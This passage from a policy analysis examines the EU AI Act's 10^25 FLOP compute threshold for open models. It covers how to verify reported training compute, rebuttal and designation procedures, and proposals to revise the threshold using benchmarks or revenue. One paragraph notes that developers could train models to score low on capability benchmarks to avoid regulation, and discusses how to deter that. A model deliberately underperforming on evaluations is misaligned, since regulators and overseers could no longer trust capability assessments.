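The test is too coarse to confirm that a figure is accurate to within 30%, because the highest share in the table is one and a half times the lowest. A developer whose chips really averaged 35% of peak could leave a third of its tokens out of the reported count, and the result would still match Llama 4 Scout's 23%. The test is better at catching large omissions. If a developer reported 10 million H100-hours and tokens that imply 6 × 10^24 FLOP, its chips would have averaged only 17% of peak. At 25%, the same hours would give 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and at 35% they would give 1.25 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. An outsider could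 fairly ask the developer to explain the low average, but could not show that the model had crossed the threshold.

Chip-hours help estimate training compute even without a token count. At peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 would need 2.8 million hours to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations, so a 16-bit training run that used fewer H100-hours cannot have crossed it. At the 23% to 35% of peak speed shown in the table, reaching the threshold would take 8 to 12 million hours. A model that took 20 million H100-hours is therefore very probably over it, as long as the hours went into training that model. A chip-hour figure for Kimi K3 would help considerably in determining whether it crossed the threshold.

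The AI Office can check compute figures against energy use, which outsiders cannot do, because the European Commission includes energy consumption in the technical documentation. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 8 million hours would use at most 5.6 gigawatt-hours in the chips alone. Electricity bills, and cloud invoices if the provider rented its chips, are harder for the provider to alter because another company issues them. The AI Office can use them to confirm the hours but not the number of operations, and a data centre's bill may cover many other jobs. Exempt providers do not have to document their energy use either.

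Test scores are a weaker check on reported compute. Epoch AI's score-based estimate of DeepSeek-V2's training compute was 4.6 times too high, and distillation can also lead outsiders to overestimate compute. A high score is a reason to ask for the token count, but it is weak evidence that a stated count is false.

DeepSeek-V3 is a milder case, with a 13% gap between the usual estimate of its training compute and one based on its engineers' later count. The developer's figure was higher, so nobody had reason to suspect concealment. Outsiders can find a discrepancy of that size only if the developer publishes a detailed count.

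### Audits and stronger proof

Illinois's SB 315 relies on independent audits. An auditor with access to a developer's internal records could check the token counts and chip-hours that outsiders cannot verify. But the law applies only above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimates for open models are all lower. Audits are also unlikely to catch a developer whose undercount puts its model below the threshold, since that developer would not think it had to be audited.

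The Commission could obtain much of the same evidence through an information request. The most useful reply would follow the suggestion by Casper and colleagues of an itemised account of compute, with a reason for each exclusion. In the EU, such an account could list:

- tokens in pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with the active parameters of the model;
- tokens generated as private synthetic data, including discarded ones, with the active parameters of the model that wrote them;
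- any weights the provider started from and the compute behind them;
- chip-hours and measured speed for each stage.

With this list, an official could recalculate the total in an afternoon and compare the architecture-based and hardware-based estimates for each stage, but would still have to trust that the provider had left nothing out.

A stronger check would be to repeat parts of the training run. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals so that they can resume after a failure. If a provider kept these copies and the data used between them, an inspector could pick a few intervals at random, repeat the training and check whether the resulting weights nearly match the saved ones. Repeating a thousandth of a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 8,000 H100-hours at 35% of peak throughput. An unbroken series of copies from the random starting weights to the released model would make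 it hard to hide pretraining, and for an open model anyone could confirm that the last copy matches the public weights. The method would miss the compute used to generate synthetic data, because generating text does not change the weights of the model being trained.

The guidelines do not ask providers to keep such copies. Repeating training exactly is also difficult because thousands of chips working in parallel produce small rounding differences, so an inspector would have to decide how much difference to accept. Chips could also keep tamper-proof records of their work, but this would require changes to the hardware or to the software that runs it.

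Today the Commission can request token counts from logs, chip-hours from the job scheduler, and bills from suppliers, and it can fine a provider for a misleading answer. That should be enough to catch a provider whose reported compute is wrong by a factor of two. For a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pretraining estimate is 3% below the threshold, whether it crosses the threshold would depend on which operations the Commission decides to count.

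## Capable open models below 10^25 FLOP and the review of the threshold

The Act treats training compute as evidence of "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is the only reason it matters whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro used slightly more or slightly less than 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission interprets this definition as a standard that rises as the best models improve (Section 2.3.3 of the guidelines). The same model could therefore have high-impact capabilities in 2024 and lack them in 2026. The 10^25 FLOP threshold has not changed since 2023.

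According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the training compute of the most advanced systems has doubled about every six months. Three years at that pace is six doublings, a factor of 64. If 10^25 FLOP separated the most advanced systems from the rest in December 2023, the equivalent threshold for December 2026 is about 6.4 × 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B, the open model with the highest estimated training compute, used about a seventeenth of that.

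### Capability against compute

The largest developers use more compute each year, but the compute needed to reach a given level of performance is falling. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of about five to fourteen months. If the trend has continued, a developer could now match a model that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The confidence interval gives a range of 7 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the top of which is half of what DeepSeek-V3 used. The estimate is also uncertain because it comes from tests of how well models predict text, which is a narrow measure of what they can do.

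The effect was already visible among open models in 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares DeepSeek-V3 with rival models on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and GPQA-Diamond, which has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour.

| Model | Pretraining estimate (FLOP) | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 75.9% | 59.1% |
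| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 71.6% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 73.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | Not published | 72.6% | 49.9% |

Llama 3.1 405B used almost 12 times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 and scored lower on both tests. Qwen2.5 72B came within about two points of Llama with a fifth of the compute. DeepSeek ran these comparisons itself and had an interest in the result. But Epoch AI, estimating compute from test scores, wrongly put Qwen2.5 72B above 10^25 FLOP, which also suggests that training compute doesn't reliably track test scores.

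The 2026 models probably widen the gap. The eight-month trend implies that a developer in September 2026 would need about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP to match Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used 4.3 × 10^24. Since DeepSeek had already beaten Llama with less compute in 2024, V4.1-Flash should be well ahead of Llama. Yet the Act presumes systemic risk for Llama and not for V4.1-Flash.

This shows that the threshold is a poor way to rank open models. Whether V4.1-Flash belongs in the stricter class depends on how it compares with the best models of 2026, most of which are closed, and both models may fall short of those. A worse error would be to leave out an open model that stays under 10^25 FLOP but comes close to the best closed models. The Commission has not explained how close a model must come to belong in the stricter class.

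### Arguing that a model is not among the most advanced

The Act provides a way to correct each kind of error. A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts if it has not finished training. Under Section 2.3.3, its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

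The European Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. Both points could help open models. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro is over 10^25 FLOP, it is over by a few percent, so its compute is weak evidence and the decision would depend on its test scores. Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times the threshold, but by its August 2027 deadline Meta should easily be able to show that the model is no longer among the best.

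A provider that contests the presumption remains bound by the duties until the Commission notifies it that it accepts the arguments, and Section 2.3.3 sets no deadline for the decision. If Kimi K3 is over the threshold, Moonshot AI would have to run adversarial tests and track serious incidents while it waited. Even after an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, which could happen through further reinforcement learning on the same model.

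The Commission does not accept existing or planned safety measures as grounds for leaving the systemic-risk class. A developer cannot argue that its model poses no systemic risk because it refuses to help with cyberattacks. In the Commission's view, the model still poses the risk, and the provider can use the refusals later to meet its duty to reduce it. The rule suits open models particularly well, since anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away.

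A provider may also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) supports this argument because the Act defines systemic risk separately, as a risk with a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach or its likely harm to health, safety, rights or society. With safety measures excluded, the provider would have to rely mainly on narrow reach or the absence of plausible harm, which is hard to argue for a capable model that anyone in Europe can download.

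The procedure also handles ageing models awkwardly. A provider presents its arguments with its notification, when its model is newest and its case weakest. If the Commission designated the model by its own decision, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months and every six months after that, if it has new reasons (Section 2.3.5). The guidelines describe no such route for a model that entered the class through its compute, so a provider that notified on time has no clear way to ask for its model to be removed, even though every model should eventually leave the class as the level moves.

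### Designating a model below the threshold

The second correction is the Commission's power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the compute used for training;
- the types of input and output;
- benchmark results and other evaluations of capability;
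- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

Two of these criteria fit open models poorly because people can download them without registering. A provider that sells access through its own website knows how many firms use its model, but the developer of a free download can only count downloads, including repeat downloads and those by automated systems. The capability criterion suits open models better because the Commission can run its own tests on the public weights without the provider's help.

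*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power to designate ESM3, a model that generates proteins, even though it took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. The argument rests partly on ESM3's unusual types of input and output. However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and its indicative criterion for these is built around language, images and video, so a protein model would need to be unusually versatile to qualify.

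There is no public sign that the Commission has designated an open model, or accepted a provider's arguments for one above the threshold. It could have decided a case without announcing it. It has also had little time, since its enforcement powers began in August 2026.

### The review of the number

Lawmakers expected the threshold to change. Recital 111 of the Act, on the European Commission's website, describes it as an initial figure to be adjusted over time for better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and supplemented with benchmarks. Article 51(3), in the copy on ai-act-law.eu, says that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary. A delegated act is a measure that the Commission adopts alone, although the Parliament or the Council can block it. The word "shall" makes this a duty, but the Commission judges when an amendment is necessary.

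Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that, as the duties approached, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief member states in September 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the presumption. A higher threshold would be enough for governments that want relief for their companies, but experts who want the right models in the class also need a test for capable models below the threshold.

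The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, released six outside studies that October. In one of them, part of *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews of the compute threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. The Joint Research Centre (2025) also published studies on benchmarks for capability and on reach as a sign of systemic risk. All six are expert advice and do not bind the Commission.

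LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note from February 2026, in which the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year and de-prioritised the criteria for systemic risk. Those priorities would favour changing the threshold over improving the criteria. By April, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had still not committed to an update.

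Lawmakers could have changed the 10^25 FLOP threshold directly in the Digital Omnibus, but the Commission had preferred to keep it separate from that wider simplification. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists later dates, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools among the main changes, but nothing on compute.

The Scientific Panel started too late to have shaped a decision in 2026. The Commission appointed its members in June, and on 23 November they were still scoping their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The compute threshold was not among the listed topics, although members could propose others. In the same month, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described an open letter in which three civil-society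 groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked the EU to enforce the existing rules fully and build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute, but did not ask for a different threshold.

At the beginning of December 2026, the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission appeared to have published no proposal to change it.

### What each option would do to open models

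| Option | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10^25 FLOP | In | Uncertain | Probably in | Out |
| Raise to 2 × 10^25 | In | Out | In if trained on more than 32 trillion tokens | Out |
| Raise to 10^26 | Out | Out | Almost certainly out | Out |
| Benchmark score, with GPT-4o as the reference | Probably in | Very probably in | Very probably in | Probably in |
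| Benchmark score, with a leading 2026 model as the reference | Out | Uncertain | Uncertain | Out |
| 10^25 FLOP plus revenue above $500 million | In | Uncertain | Depends on revenue | Out |

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would match the American laws and remove the presumption of systemic risk for every open model with a published or estimated compute total. The free and open-source models among them would regain their exemptions from documentation requirements, so the AI Office would lose its main routine source of information about them. If the Commission raised the threshold before August 2027, Meta might never have to treat Llama 3.1 405B as a systemic-risk model.

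A smaller increase, to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would resolve whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro is above or below the threshold. But Mistral Large 2, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would become the borderline case, and its compute estimate is the least reliable of all.

The case for raising the threshold depends on defining models with systemic risk relative to the most advanced models of the day, so that the threshold rises as those models improve. If the concern is a fixed level of danger, the threshold should fall, because a model that could help someone plan a cyberattack in 2024 can still do so after others overtake it, and the compute needed to build an equally capable model keeps falling. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours the relative view, while its definition of systemic risk also covers foreseeable harm.

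**Benchmarks.** Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked out a capability test for the Joint Research Centre. They took the scores of more than 30 models on four benchmarks and used principal component analysis, a method that finds the combination of scores along which the models differ most. They treated this combination as a measure of general capability:

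| Benchmark | What it contains | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions with ten options | 2.60 |
| MATH level 5 | Hard mathematics problems | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 |

Each result is expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, and a model's score is the sum of its four weighted results minus 5.25. The regulator picks a reference model at the border of the class and uses its score as the threshold. For example, if the reference model is GPT-4o, the threshold is 0.99.

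To save money, testing would stop early for a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro, and at the next step for one that scored below 40% on GPQA-Diamond or 45% on MATH level 5. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer these percentages only as illustrations. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B would all pass the MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond steps, based on the scores DeepSeek published. On those two tests alone, the formula would place DeepSeek-V3 0.39 above GPT-4o, Llama 0.06 above it and Qwen 0.06 below it. The other two tests could change the totals, but a capability test would not rank these models in order of their compute.

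The choice of reference model matters more than the formula. A test based on GPT-4o, released in May 2024, would cover many open models from 2026, including some trained with less than half of 10^25 FLOP. A test based on a leading 2026 model would exclude most of them. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the regulator, so the most contested question is still political.

They also recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, which would have meant two revisions between publication and December 2026. In 2025 they suspected that HumanEval was saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to its maximum to tell apart. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* also raises concerns about saturation and the rapid turnover of benchmarks. For that reason, it proposes capability tests only as an option alongside compute and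 supports compute as an imperfect indicator for now.

Developers could cheat by training a model to score low on the benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to deter this, since developers use the same scores to advertise, and they would use the regulator's own result if it were much higher than the developer's. For open models, the regulator could check every published score itself, which makes the benchmark test easier to enforce than the compute count.

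A revenue condition like the $500 million one in California's law would exempt small firms and research institutes. Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba would easily exceed it, but outsiders seldom see the accounts that would show whether DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Mistral do. The Commission can amend thresholds and add capability indicators by delegated act, but a revenue condition would probably require new legislation because it measures neither compute nor capability.

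Revenue is also a poor guide to the effects of an open model. A company can give away a very capable model, earn almost nothing from it and still reach millions of users through other firms' products. The revenue condition makes sense as a limit on the cost of compliance, but it would fail as a test of risk for the developers who charge least.

### Compute as a first filter

None of the alternatives can replace compute before training begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that compute is the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, the developer can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Verifiability is the weakest of these advantages for models near the threshold. The correlation also holds across many orders of magnitude but breaks down within the factor of ten or so that separates the large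 open models.

A compute threshold can tolerate such errors if something else catches them. Checking it takes a developer an afternoon of arithmetic, and it spares the thousands of developers far below it from running any tests. To correct errors, the Act lets providers rebut the presumption and lets the Commission designate models below the threshold. But if tens of models cross 10^25 FLOP, the Commission may have to judge many rebuttals at once, and nobody has to notify it of a capable model at 4 × 10^24. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of rebuttals, but more of the capable models would go unnoticed unless the Commission also routinely tested the strongest open models below it.

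Cohere, which would itself face compute-based rules, argues in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. This is a good objection to using compute as the final test of risk, but a weaker one to using it as an initial filter, because a filter only has to be right often enough to save effort.

### Compute at the time of use

The training-compute threshold does not count the compute used to run a model. In Ansari's example, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24, a tenth of the European threshold, in a model that uses repeated sampling and longer reasoning. Ansari also points to tool-using agents, where much of the ability comes from the software around the model. On this view, training compute is useful for initial screening but is not enough to support a whole regulatory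 system.

Adding this compute to the cumulative total would not work for an open model, because the provider has no record of how long the model reasons when other people run it, and the total would keep growing after release even though the model had not changed. It makes more sense to account for this compute in a capability test, where an evaluator can allow a model generous reasoning time and measure how far its scores rise.

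The proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues does this only in part. It lets the model reason step by step, but scores it on a single run or the average of three runs, not on the best of several attempts, and requires only basic tools for programming agents. They chose simple conditions because they wanted to compare models with one another, which does not require maximum performance. That works if extra compute helps every model about equally. If it helps some open models much more than others, the test would underrate the models that gain most, and their users could find this out before the regulator did.
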